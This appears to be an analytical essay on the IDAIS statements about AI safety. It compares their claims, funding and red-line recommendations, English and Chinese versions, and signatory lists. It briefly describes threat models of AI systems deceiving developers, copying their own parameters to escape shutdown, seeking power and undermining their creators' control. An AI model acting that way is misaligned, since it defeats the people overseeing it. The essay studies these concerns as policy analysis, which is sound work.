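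The reading is right about loss of control. It is less accurate about misuse, since the Oxford signatories had already complained about the safety filters of 2023. Part of the Shanghai signatories' warning was also about future systems. Concordia AI quotes them as saying that increasing evidence suggests "advanced future AI systems may deceive humans and escape our control". Anyone who predicts from the misbehaviour of present systems that future ones will escape must also believe that the behaviour will persist as systems become more capable and that developers will fail to train it out of them. Two signatories could accept the same experiments and still disagree about both assumptions.

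As remedies, the signatories called for more rigorous evaluation and monitoring by developers, verifiable global red lines, and research on AI that is "safe by design", so that safety does not have to be added at the end.

In London in April 2026, the signatories described existing systems at much greater length. According to the statement, which Tsinghua AIR reproduces, frontier AI systems complete coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks. They can also find and exploit weaknesses in the world's most closely examined software, including every major operating system and browser.

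The claims about biology distinguish more between levels of capability. The signatories say that within two years, AI systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. Controlled studies had found that people who used AI wrote much better virology protocols than people who had only the internet. By mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. Models trained on genomes had also designed viable new organisms.

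The signatories concluded that lower-level biological capabilities are coming within reach of non-experts. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence they describe. Answering questions about a pathogen better than a virologist does is different from enabling an untrained person to make one, and the signatories mentioned help with only some of the laboratory steps. They also didn't name the studies, so a reader can't tell from the statement which experiments they found convincing.

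The signatories' most specific forecast is that within a year even non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will be able to use certain kinds of cyberattack that used to require a state's resources. They defined non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies that intend to misuse AI and are able to. Unlike the Oxford forecast, this one has a date and uses "will" instead of "may". Anyone can check in April 2027 whether it came true, although people could disagree about which capabilities "certain" covers. They also expected significant damage from cyberattacks in the coming year.

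A scientist who signs such a forecast risks being visibly wrong within months, so the signature is better evidence of what the scientist believes. But nearly all the added detail is about misuse. The London text mentions loss of control once, in a list of future risks, and says the trouble with cyberattacks should serve as a warning of them. It does not use the word "existential", which appeared in the Oxford, Beijing and Shanghai statements.

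### From prohibition to controlled access

The recommendations changed along with the claims. In Oxford, the signatories wanted governments to shut down any AI system that crossed a red line, together with all its copies. In Beijing, they said no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. Two years later in London, they wrote that some frontier systems could carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, but did not ask anyone to shut those systems down.

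They recommended instead that governments and developers jointly set cyber capability thresholds, and that any model above a threshold be tested before release and its release delayed if necessary. A legal agreement should make this binding. Developers should first give the model to trusted defenders, who could fix the weaknesses it finds. When developers later give other users access, they should check those users' identities. For biology, the signatories wanted to restrict the most dangerous capabilities and datasets to validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions.

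The London text does not mention red lines or acknowledge that anyone has crossed one. Its wording is compatible with several explanations. Perhaps no one has crossed one, since the Beijing line covers autonomous attacks with serious consequences, and an AI system that attacks a hospital on a criminal's instructions might not count as autonomous. The signatories may also have concluded that banning a capability is pointless once several companies have built it, or the participants may have been different people with different views.

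London's recommendations are also more closely tied to stated reasons. One proposal is that developers remove dangerous biological material from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The signatories explained that this is one of the few measures that might work for such models, and that it may slow the spread of dangerous capabilities but is not a lasting solution by itself. Their explanation shows what effect they expected the measure to have and how confident they were in it.

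Even so, someone could sign for other reasons. A company that sells access to its own models would benefit from regulation that burdened competitors who give theirs away, and a government might welcome identity checks as a way to see what its citizens do with AI. Unlike a Beijing signatory, however, such a signatory would also have endorsed thirty claims and would have to be willing to defend them.

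### One third of the research budget

The demand for a fixed share of research money is precise enough to be a good test of how much a recommendation can reveal. In Oxford, the signatories called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The Beijing signatories repeated the figure. The Venice signatories proposed international funds for safety and verification research that should grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research and development spending. The London signatories wanted governments to fund sustained safety research but mentioned no share.

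Someone who supports the figure because they fear loss of control has to believe that research can make advanced AI controllable and that a lack of money is part of what is holding that research back. They also have to believe that the results will arrive before the dangerous systems do and that developers will be willing to use them. The signatories stated some of these beliefs, writing in Oxford that adequate safety would take "immense research progress" and in Beijing that the field would need additional funding to grow. They did not explain in either text why the right share is a third rather than a tenth or a half.

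People could also support it for other reasons. Safety researchers would get more money. A company that mainly worries about unreliable products could count its reliability work as safety research, because the signatories didn't define where safety research begins. The figure could also appeal to people who want AI to develop more slowly.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on AI research, of which $50 million goes to safety. If its total budget stays the same, a one-third rule raises safety spending to about $333 million and cuts other research by 30%, from $950 million to about $667 million. To keep its other research at $950 million, the company would have to increase safety spending to $475 million and its total budget to $1.425 billion. Both options comply with the rule, but only the first slows the company's work on more powerful AI, so a signatory who wants a slowdown and one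 who opposes it can each have their preferred outcome in mind.

All these supporters believe that developers were spending too little on something they call safety. This is real agreement, and someone who thinks AI is already safe enough would not share it. But the agreement is much less than a shared understanding of how AI becomes dangerous.

The later change to "a significant fraction" is hard to interpret for the same reason. The signatories may have begun to doubt the number, or they may have preferred wording that more people could agree to. The Venice proposal also concerned new international funds, with contributions from states, philanthropists and companies, so it didn't directly replace the demand on individual developers.

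### The ban on self-replication

The Beijing signatories wanted no AI system to be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". People who worry about loss of control usually imagine a system gaining access to its own parameters, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour. It then copies them to computers outside its developer's reach and gets them running there. They consider this dangerous because the copies would keep running even after the developer noticed and shut down the original.

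For this to happen, a system would need both the ability to copy itself and some tendency to do so, but the rule concerns only the ability. A scientist who is sure no AI system will ever want to survive could sign it as a precaution against criminals, who might tell a system to spread itself like a computer virus. A regulator might sign because the same statement calls for governments to register powerful models, and a model that copies itself would make the register useless. A company might see an unauthorised copy as stolen property.

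The power-seeking line differs in this respect because it forbids actions. A signatory would see a need for it only if they thought AI systems might take such actions, whether because of their training or because someone told them to. That narrows a signatory's possible reasons a little, though the word "unduly" widens them again.

People may also disagree about what the ban on self-improvement prohibits. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about red lines for AI systems that do AI research. The researchers were divided on whether such lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. One was that self-improvement is hard to define, since it is unclear whether compiler optimisation, in which software automatically makes a program run faster, should count. Another participant said that the more concrete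 a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger behind it.

The Beijing wording has both problems. If an engineer asks an AI system to rewrite code that will train its successor, the engineer has approved the work and arguably assisted it, so the rule seems to permit it. If the engineer approves a thousand such changes a day without reading them, one signatory might say that a person is still in charge and another that the line has been crossed. They would discover that they disagreed only when someone tried to enforce the rule.

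As with the budget, all these supporters share a minimal belief, which is that an AI system might one day be able to copy or improve itself without people's help, and that this would be bad. In early 2024 many people would have dismissed the first part as science fiction, so even this minimal agreement excludes some opinions.

### Probabilities, mechanisms and dissent

The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London signatories gave no numerical probability for any of the dangers they described, and the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement contains none. They used words such as "may", "could", "likely" and "serious risk". Such wording is normal in a political document, but it hides the differences that matter most for policy. A government that puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in a thousand might pay for more research, while one that puts it at one in five might want to stop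 the most advanced projects.

The signatories also didn't explain in these texts how people would lose control. The Beijing red lines include behaviours that could be steps towards it, such as deception and self-replication, but the signatories didn't connect them into a sequence. In Oxford they had mentioned a different danger, that AI systems which do exactly what their designers want could weaken existing institutions. A society might lose control in this way without any system escaping or deceiving anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related argument that people can lose control when AI causes enough disruption, even if no AI system gains it.

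The Shanghai signatories came closest to defining loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes them as using the term for general-purpose AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control" and so pose catastrophic and existential risks. The quoted wording closely follows the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, given in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), but the report adds "with no clear path to regaining control". An AI system that escaped control for a week, did catastrophic damage and was then contained might count as loss of control under the Shanghai wording but not under the report's.

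Both definitions describe the outcome but not how it comes about. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and lists possible sources of loss of control, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a system's goals, and misalignment with human intent or values. But the list doesn't show which sources matter most or how they work together.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, reviewed many definitions of loss of control and found no overall consensus. Some authors think it requires a system more intelligent than humans, while Russell, one of the IDAIS conveners, has written only of a "sufficiently capable machine". Authors also differ on whether people could recover from it. Stix and colleagues proposed separating milder cases from extreme ones by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop.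 At one end are deviations, which cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, and at the other is strict loss of control, such as the extinction of humanity. One IDAIS signatory could use "loss of control" to mean a deviation while another uses it to mean the strict kind.

People can want AI under human control without having any mechanism in mind. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Yao noted that several experts expect AI to become smarter than humans and therefore hard to control, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. Yao also said that nobody can predict what profound changes AI will bring, but that people can live better if safety governance works well. This uncertainty is a reasonable basis for caution, and would remain so even if the belief that AI systems will deceive their developers turned out to be wrong.

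The four complete texts record no dissent among the signatories. They contain no reservations, minority opinions or lists of open questions on which the signatories differed. If Dellsén is right, such a list would have made their agreement on the other points more convincing. The signatories came closest to recording a disagreement in Venice, where they distinguished the many experts who think human-level AI is imminent from those who only think it likely within decades, but they did not say which group they belonged to.

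## Where versions of the same statement differ

Scientists with very different expectations could sign the English version of the Oxford forecast because it contains the word "may". The Chinese version has no such word. The Venice and London statements also differ between the two languages, and there are two English versions of the Venice statement. Some of these differences change an empirical claim or a forecast, while others only affect a recommendation.

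### Oxford

CHAI published the English and Chinese texts on the same page. In the English text, the signatories believe that AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, but in the Chinese text they believe that it 将…构成 (literally "will constitute") one. The character 将 marks the future in formal writing and expresses no doubt. The translator could have used 可能 ("may"), which appears three times earlier in the same paragraph, including in the sentence about AI escaping human control.

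The difference is smaller than it looks, because both sentences describe a risk and neither predicts a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1% could sign either version, but someone who thinks it's an open question whether AI will ever be that dangerous could comfortably sign only the English one.

The claim about safety filters is broader in Chinese. The English version refers to filters, which are programs that block harmful requests or answers. The Chinese version refers to 安全措施, "safety measures", which might also include a developer's precautions against the theft of its models. Tricking a chatbot was enough to test the English claim, but it doesn't test those precautions.

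Two recommendations also differ. In the English version, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross red lines. In the Chinese version, they "must" (必须) prove this to obtain the regulators' "approval" (批准), which sounds more like a licence. The English version also calls AI safety a "global public good", while the Chinese version calls it a "common interest" (共同利益). To economists, a public good is something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others, so markets tend to underfund it. A common interest is anything that benefits everyone. The Venice translation uses 公共产品, the standard Chinese term for a public good.

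The Chinese translation of the opening sentence on the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, differs from CHAI's. CHAI's version uses 不可容忍 ("intolerable") to describe the risks, while the organisers' version uses 不可接受 ("unacceptable"). The meaning is almost the same, but the organisers evidently did not treat the Chinese wording as fixed.

### Venice in Chinese

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) reproduces an "official Chinese translation" of the Venice statement, followed by what it calls the English original. The most important difference concerns testing. In the English version, the signatories wrote that testing, evaluation and assurance before deployment "are not sufficient", while in the Chinese version, "current" (当前的) measures of this kind are "far from sufficient" (远不够充分).

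The English sentence is about the limits of any check developers do before release, which is why the signatories went on to recommend monitoring afterwards. The Chinese sentence is about how good today's checks are, so a scientist who expects better tests to solve the problem could accept it but would have to reject the English one. Still, the signatories also wrote in both languages that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model, so the full Chinese text does include doubts about testing in general.

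The forecast is weaker in the Chinese version. In English, experts agree that AI matching or surpassing human intelligence is "likely" in the coming decades, and many expect it "imminently". In Chinese, experts "generally agree" (普遍认同) that such AI "may" (可能会) arrive in that period, and many think it will come "sooner" (更快). A researcher who expects such AI in fifteen years could agree with "sooner" but not with "imminently".

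The next sentence is broader in Chinese. The English version warns that misuse or loss of control of "these AI systems", meaning those that match or surpass human intelligence, could be catastrophic. The Chinese version leaves out "these", so it could apply to any AI system, including those that existed in 2024.

### The two English texts of the Venice statement

Noema printed the recommendations from the Venice meeting and described them as complete, but its version differs in several places from the text IDAIS released. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, keeps the IDAIS text under the date 8 September 2024. Noema's editor-in-chief co-founded the institute that co-hosted the meeting.

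| Subject | Noema | Archived text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the research funds | "a third of AI research and development" | "a significant fraction" of global AI research and development spending |
| What a safety case must show | "a low probability of harm", in a transparent and explainable way | "a quantitative analysis" that would convince scientists the design is safe |
| The international body's work on regulations | Development and "eventual auditing" | Development and "auditing" |
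| Duty of engineers to protect the public | States could mandate it | States could stipulate it |

The archived text is almost certainly the final one. The English original that Tsinghua AIR published on 18 September has the same wording, and Tsinghua AIR took its article from a social media account that appears to belong to the Safe AI Forum. The official Chinese translation also matches the archived text on the two main points: funds should reach a 重要比例 ("significant proportion") of spending, and developers should 量化 ("quantify") the safety of their systems.

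Noema therefore probably printed an earlier draft, although neither the magazine nor the organisers explain the discrepancy. The Chinese wording slightly supports this. The archived English says stricter safeguards "are needed" for advanced systems, while the Chinese has 我们则必须采用 ("we must adopt"), which is closer to Noema's "we must move to". The translator may have started from the draft and updated the translation later, but may also have chosen the phrase independently.

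If Noema's text was a draft, somebody deliberately removed the figure of one third, which had appeared in both the Oxford and Beijing statements. A scientist thinking of 5% and one thinking of 30% can both sign a demand for "a significant fraction". The removal wouldn't show that anyone objected to one third, since the drafters may have thought it made less sense for new international funds than for a company's budget.

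The change to the safety case affects what the signatories would accept as evidence, which is one of the things members of an epistemic community are supposed to share, though neither the safety case nor the funding target is an empirical claim. Suppose a developer shows by extensive statistical testing that its system very rarely causes harm, but can't explain how the system works. The developer might meet the archived standard if the scientific community found the statistics convincing, but would probably fail Noema's, which requires an explainable demonstration. The final version also lets scientists decide what they find convincing, so it would produce a clear verdict only if they already judged evidence in similar ways.

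### The Beijing and Shanghai excerpts

The organisers' page puts a short English excerpt from each of these statements beside a Chinese one. The Beijing excerpts, about the Cold War, match closely, although the Chinese has 合作 ("cooperation") where the English has "coordination".

The English and Chinese excerpts from the Shanghai statement come from different parts of it. The English excerpt is the claim that some AI systems already show the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' control. The Chinese excerpt is a subtitle about the aim of ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI "to safeguard human well-being". Since the excerpts are not translations of each other, the difference between them is not evidence that the Chinese statement omits the claim. Concordia AI quotes the claim in the same English words as the organisers.

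In the Shanghai statement, the Chinese word for "propensity" matters most. If it meant only "possibility", the Chinese signatories would have endorsed a claim about what existing systems might do, which would be much easier to support with experiments.

### London

The London statement contains the most factual claims, and its versions have the most differences that affect those claims. Tsinghua AIR again prints an official Chinese translation and an English original.

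| Subject | English | Chinese, with a literal translation | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | "trillions of dollars" | 数千亿美元, hundreds of billions of dollars | English |
| Lives at stake | "millions of lives" | 数千万条生命, tens of millions of lives | Chinese |
| Some damage from cyberattacks | "now likely" | 已难以避免, already hard to avoid | Chinese |
| Significant damage in the coming year | "likely" | 可能, may happen | English |
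| Arrival of cyberattacks that use AI | "already upon us" | 已近在眼前, already close at hand | English |
| Help for non-experts in the laboratory | "able to assist" | 已协助, have already assisted | Chinese |
| Effect of removing dangerous biology from training data | "may meaningfully slow proliferation" | 可以有效减缓扩散, can effectively slow proliferation | Chinese |

The Chinese figures for money and lives are each wrong by a factor of about ten, in opposite directions. This is an easy mistake to make because Chinese builds large numbers from separate words for ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), so a translator can't convert "million" or "trillion" word for word. "Trillions" would be 数万亿 and "millions" 数百万. The ratio of money to lives at stake is roughly a million dollars per life in the English version and ten thousand in the Chinese. This difference was probably not negotiated. Neither version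 gives a source for its figures.

The laboratory claim matters more for shared knowledge. Researchers could show that AI is able to help non-experts by testing its answers to laboratory questions, but they would need to have watched people do the work to show that it has already helped non-experts complete some of the steps.

The English and Chinese versions both say that non-state actors "will" gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, but they describe those actors differently. The English version says they have "minimal capacity", while the official translation says they have 资源极为有限, "extremely limited resources". Tsinghua AIR's Chinese summary refers instead to limited technical ability, and Tsinghua University's English account to "minimal technical capacity". A skilled programmer with no money would fit the official translation, while a rich criminal group with no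 programmers would fit the two summaries, and one might gain the capability before the other.

The two versions also define non-state actors differently. The English footnote requires them to be non-governmental. The Chinese footnote covers actors "without government authorisation" (未经政府授权) and adds that their motives include ideology and economic gain. A criminal group that a government hires to attack a foreign power grid would be a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. This could make it harder to decide in April 2027 whether the forecast came true.

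Finally, the signatories recommend in the English text that states commit to "prevention efforts", and in the Chinese text that states commit to 共同努力防范, "working together to prevent", the threats. This difference in a recommendation is small, since the signatories also call for coordinated action elsewhere in the English text.

### Mistakes or agreement on a direction

The versions may differ because the signatories agreed that AI could do enormous damage and that safety research needs much more money, but left the amounts vague because they could not agree on them. Another possible explanation is that translators and editors made small changes that nobody negotiated.

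The second explanation better fits the differences between the Chinese and English versions. If Chinese participants had insisted on milder or stronger claims, most of the changes should go in the same direction, but in the London statement some make the claims milder and others make them stronger, sometimes within the same sentence. The Venice and London translations both use 可能 for "may" in some places and "likely" in others, although 很可能 would have been closer to "likely".

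The Venice translation also translates "safety case" in three different ways, roughly as "argument", "case" and "report". It renders "responsible scaling policies" (companies' plans for adding safeguards as their models become more capable) as 负责扩大政策, which reads more like "policies in charge of expansion". The translation was probably not negotiated line by line, since the negotiators would likely have noticed this mistake.

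The difference in the definition of non-state actors is harder to explain as a translation mistake, because the English footnote has nothing like the Chinese phrase about motives. The translator may have worked from another draft, or somebody may have rewritten the definition for Chinese readers. If the change was deliberate, an obvious reason would be the question of which hackers count as acting for a government, but there is no direct evidence of this.

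The change from a third to "a significant fraction" fits the first explanation better, because both versions are in English and the difference cannot be a translation error. But this is only one case, and it concerns funding, so it does not show that the signatories also disagreed about the size of the risks.

Even if the London figures are simple mistakes, the signatures are poor evidence that the signatories had a particular number of deaths or dollars in mind. Tsinghua AIR published both versions on one page more than five weeks after the meeting, and the discrepancy was still there. The people involved either had not compared the numbers or did not think they mattered enough to correct. By contrast, the demand for a third of research budgets is the same in the English and Chinese texts from Oxford, as one would expect if people had chosen that figure deliberately.

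### Which text people signed

Unlike treaties in more than one language, which usually specify which versions are authoritative, the Oxford, Venice and London statements have no such clause. Tsinghua AIR calls the English text of all three the original, so the participants probably drafted them in English. But CHAI presents the Oxford versions simply as the "English statement" and the "Chinese statement", with one list of signatories below both.

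None of the hosts' accounts specifies which language version the signatories were given, or whether anyone edited the text after they had agreed to it. It is therefore not certain that every signatory of the Venice statement saw the final wording on funding before signing, although the organisers may well have asked them to approve it.

If everyone signed the English version, the differences in the Chinese version are evidence about the translators, not about what Chinese scientists believe. But they would still affect readers. A Chinese official who relies on the official translation of the London statement will read that leading scientists from both countries see tens of millions of lives at stake, about ten times the number in the English version.

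## Who signed and how they came to be there

The organisers present the dialogues as meetings of leading AI scientists from China and the West. The signature lists that IDAIS published for the first four statements contain 106 signatures by 58 people. Twenty-five of them are mainly scientists, of whom 13 work in China and 12 elsewhere. The other 33 are legal scholars, political scientists, company managers, former diplomats and the organisers' own employees. These totals leave out the London meeting, because Tsinghua University's article names only the four conveners in its text and shows the full list as a picture.

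### Countries and professions

| Statement | Signatories | China | United States | Canada | Britain | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 19 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Beijing | 24 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Venice | 31 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Shanghai | 32 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The table assigns people to countries by their employer at the time of signing, even where IDAIS has since updated their post. For example, IDAIS now lists the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield at Johns Hopkins University, but CHAI's original Oxford list has her at the University of Toronto. The table counts employees of the Safe AI Forum as American from 2024 onwards because the Forum is a US non-profit, according to its *Our mission*. Of the four people listed without a post, the table puts Fu Ying in China, Dan Baer and Maria Eitel in the United States, and Benjamin Prud'homme in Canada.

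More Chinese people sign when the meeting is in China. They made up 21% of the signatories at Oxford and 35% in Venice, but 54% in Beijing and 47% in Shanghai. The American signatories include many organisers. In Venice, five of the 11 worked for FAR.AI or the Safe AI Forum.

| Statement | Scientists | Governance and policy specialists | Company staff | Officials and diplomats, past or present | Organisers' staff |
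|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 13 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Beijing | 13 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Venice | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shanghai | 13 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The lists grew from 19 names to 32, but the number of scientists was 13 each time. This is partly luck, since several people could be counted in more than one column. Tang Jie is both a professor at Tsinghua and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models. Sam Bowman is a professor at New York University and works at Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude. Counting both as scientists would raise the Venice figure to 15.

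The mix of professions matters most for the Shanghai statement, which claims that some existing AI systems tend to undermine their creators' control. A machine learning researcher can check the experiments behind that claim for flaws, but a specialist in diplomacy usually has to rely on colleagues who have done so, and then the specialist's signature adds little to theirs.

The Chinese signatories also come from a small circle of institutions. Only four signed at Oxford. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both held chairs at Tsinghua, and Zhang's institute there, Tsinghua AIR, described HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI as a distinguished visiting professor. The fourth was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In Shanghai, five of the 15 Chinese signatories worked for one of the two Chinese institutes that co-hosted the meeting.

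### Who had already signed a warning about extinction

Readers can check directly whether the participants were sympathetic beforehand by looking for their names among the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), published in May, five months before the Oxford meeting. The one-sentence statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

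At least nine of the 19 Oxford signatories also signed the extinction statement. The proportion is about half both among those who work in China (two of four) and among the rest (seven of 15). The two in China are Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng. The other seven are Bengio, Russell, Gillian Hadfield, the computer scientists Dawn Song, Roger Grosse and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and the physicist Max Tegmark. Of the 13 scientists among the Oxford signatories, eight signed both statements.

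Nine is a minimum, because the Center for AI Safety's list is very long and stayed open to new names. A few of the Western signatures may therefore have been added after the Oxford meeting. The two Chinese signatures predate it, because TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported them on 31 May.

TechNode counted more than 370 signatories to the May warning and named three Chinese experts among them: Zhang, Zeng and Xianyuan Zhan, also of Tsinghua. Zhang and Zeng were also among the four Chinese signatories at Oxford in October. A random selection of Chinese AI scientists would almost certainly have included none of the three. Few senior Chinese scientists were discussing extreme risks with foreigners in 2023, so anyone looking for participants would soon have come across the same names, even without the Center's list.

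The picture changes at the later meetings.

| Statement | Signatories in China who also signed the extinction statement | Signatories elsewhere who also signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 2 of 4 | 7 of 15 |
| Beijing | 2 of 13 | 8 of 11 |
| Venice | 1 of 11 | 7 of 20 |
| Shanghai | 2 of 15 | 9 of 17 |

Across the four meetings, at least 14 of the 33 people working outside China had signed the extinction statement, but only three of the 25 working in China had. The third was Brian Tse of Concordia AI. So prior sympathy is well documented for the Western signatories and much less so for the Chinese ones.

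The other 22 did not necessarily arrive undecided. Yao, who convened the first dialogue, had not signed the extinction statement either. A Chinese scientist might have shared the worry but never heard from the American non-profit that collected the signatures, or might have preferred not to sign an American text. The comparison counts only people who had signed the statement, so it misses those who had expressed their concern only in conversation or in Chinese.

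The extinction statement is also a call for action, which people can support for different reasons. Nearly half of the Oxford group had signed it, so they already wanted AI risk to be a priority, but they may not have agreed on why AI is dangerous.

### Invitations, money and missing signatures

According to Tsinghua AIR, the four conveners called the Oxford group together. The hosts don't explain in any of their accounts how they chose the guests, how many people they approached or who declined. If many sceptics declined, or the hosts didn't ask any, the lists would look more united than the field is. Outsiders can't tell whether either happened.

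The organisers' aims suggest whom they would look for. The Safe AI Forum describes its mission as global coordination "that minimizes extreme AI risks". Someone who thinks these risks are imaginary would have little reason to attend and might not fit in. But the Forum also lists shared understanding as one way to pursue its mission, which would be a reason to invite people who were unsure about the risks.

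The organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* states that the Forum accepts no money from corporate AI labs. This removes one suspicion, that companies pay for warnings that would burden their competitors, but it doesn't make the funding neutral on AI risk. Jason Burnett, who chairs the Packard Foundation's board, and David Orr, one of its trustees, both signed the extinction statement, and the foundation later made grants for the dialogues. There is no sign that the foundation influenced who attended. Still, the participants, the organisers and at least one funder all include people who were publicly worried about AI risk before they were involved in one another's work on IDAIS.

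Some guests at Oxford did not sign. Tsinghua AIR reported that 20多位 (normally 21 to 29 people) attended and that only some of them signed. If that figure includes all 19 signatories, between 2 and 10 guests did not sign. But Tsinghua AIR was counting "top" scientists and governance experts, so it may have left out the doctoral student and the two organisers who signed, in which case between 5 and 13 of the experts did not. Nobody has named them or reported their reasons, which could range from disagreement with a sentence to an employer's rules.

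Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is one of the few attendees publicly known not to have signed. IDAIS described him as a prominent attendee in Shanghai, but its list of signatories includes two researchers from his laboratory and not him. Opposition is unlikely to be the reason, since he sat with all four IDAIS conveners on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out topics for safety research.

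The signatory lists are not fully reliable. IDAIS says Ya-Qin Zhang took part in the Venice meeting, but its Venice list omits him. The organisers' page lists him and Song as Venice signatories, and Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum as a signatory at Oxford and Beijing. If that page is right, the lists are missing four signatures, though the number of distinct people stays at 58. A name missing from one list is therefore weak evidence that the person refused to sign.

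Not every signatory helped write the text. IDAIS lists Mary Robinson, who signed the Venice statement, among the guests who joined the meeting on its second day to hear the scientists present it. She apparently signed a text that others had written, as people do with open letters. The same may be true of some company heads in Beijing, where the scientists also met chief executives on the second day. Accounts of that meeting do not make clear whether the executives who signed had been present for the drafting. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI attended the Beijing presentation and is not on the list of signatories, though no one has reported that the organisers asked him to sign.

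### Absent companies and sceptics

None of the 58 people lists a post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft. On the Chinese side, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek are missing, and Baidu appears only as Ya-Qin Zhang's former employer. These companies employ many of the people who know most about how the largest AI systems behave in training.

A company's absence from IDAIS is weak evidence of what its staff believe. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, both signed the extinction statement. Their companies may have stayed away for legal or commercial reasons, or the organisers may have preferred to keep the largest developers out of a meeting about how governments should restrain them.

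The absence of well-known sceptics matters more for the question of shared belief. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the dialogues began, has often dismissed the idea that AI will escape human control and wipe people out. He is not on any of the four IDAIS lists, and The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted his absence from the 2023 extinction statement. Zhu Song-Chun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and doubts that large language models will lead to general intelligence, is also missing from the IDAIS lists. So are researchers such as Timnit Gebru, who think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does to workers and minorities.

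There is no public record of whether IDAIS invited any of them, and they would not all have objected to the same sentences. The Decoder noted that Gary Marcus, an American critic of current AI methods, had not signed the extinction statement either, although he had just testified to the US Senate in favour of more AI regulation. Someone like Marcus could accept most of IDAIS's recommendations but object to its forecasts. Gebru might accept the Oxford claim about misinformation but not the conclusion about existential risk. The lists show what a group will sign when its best-known opponents are absent. If people with these views had attended and signed, readers could infer that the wording had survived informed opposition.

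### Eminence, company signatures and the purpose of a dialogue

Supporters of IDAIS can reply that the conveners are prominent in their fields. The Elders, an organisation of former political leaders, describe Bengio as the "most cited computer scientist" in a declaration that he and Robinson both signed. Tsinghua AIR describes Song in similar terms for AI security and privacy. People with such reputations don't need IDAIS to advance their careers, so they are less likely than a junior researcher to sign something they don't believe.

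The signatories' eminence is good evidence that competent people can hold these beliefs, but it doesn't show that competent people typically do. Tsinghua AIR calls Bengio one of the "big three" of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. The other two are Hinton and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with him for that work. Bengio and Hinton have signed IDAIS statements, while LeCun rejects the central worry. Citations reflect past research on how to build neural networks, so they don't show whether Bengio's forecast is better than LeCun's.

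A better reply is that the lists have broadened. Nobody signed at Oxford mainly as a company employee. Grosse, whom the Center for AI Safety's list also places at Anthropic, gave only his academic posts. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and his colleague Tang Jie signed at later meetings. Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed in Beijing, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI developer StepFun, signed in Shanghai. These people would have to follow the rules they were recommending, so signing could go against their own interests. The newcomers as a whole were also less publicly committed, since at least eight of the 39 people who joined after Oxford had signed the extinction statement, compared with nine of the original 19.

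What we can learn from the company signatures depends on which statement each person signed. Zhang Peng and Li Hang signed only the Beijing statement, which consists almost entirely of rules. An executive could agree that AI must never copy itself without permission and expect the rule to have no effect on the company. Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai statement, which is more surprising for someone at a developer because it makes a claim about existing systems. Bowman of Anthropic was the only other employee of a large language model developer to sign it.

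Of the four company executives who signed in Beijing, only Tian Tian of the Chinese company RealAI signed again, in Shanghai. Zhipu AI was represented twice, but by different people. Tang Jie later signed a related appeal, and Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists him among its first signatories, along with Tse and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Signing this later appeal is better evidence of a settled view than one signature at the end of a meeting, though the appeal is also about rules.

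The organisers could also answer that they never set out to conduct a survey. A dialogue meant to coordinate two rival countries needs people who are willing to talk, have influence at home and can keep a conversation private. A representative sample would have included people who think the topic is nonsense, and might have produced no statement at all. This is right as a defence of how the guests were chosen, and the choice does little to undermine the weaker claim that some senior scientists in both countries are worried.

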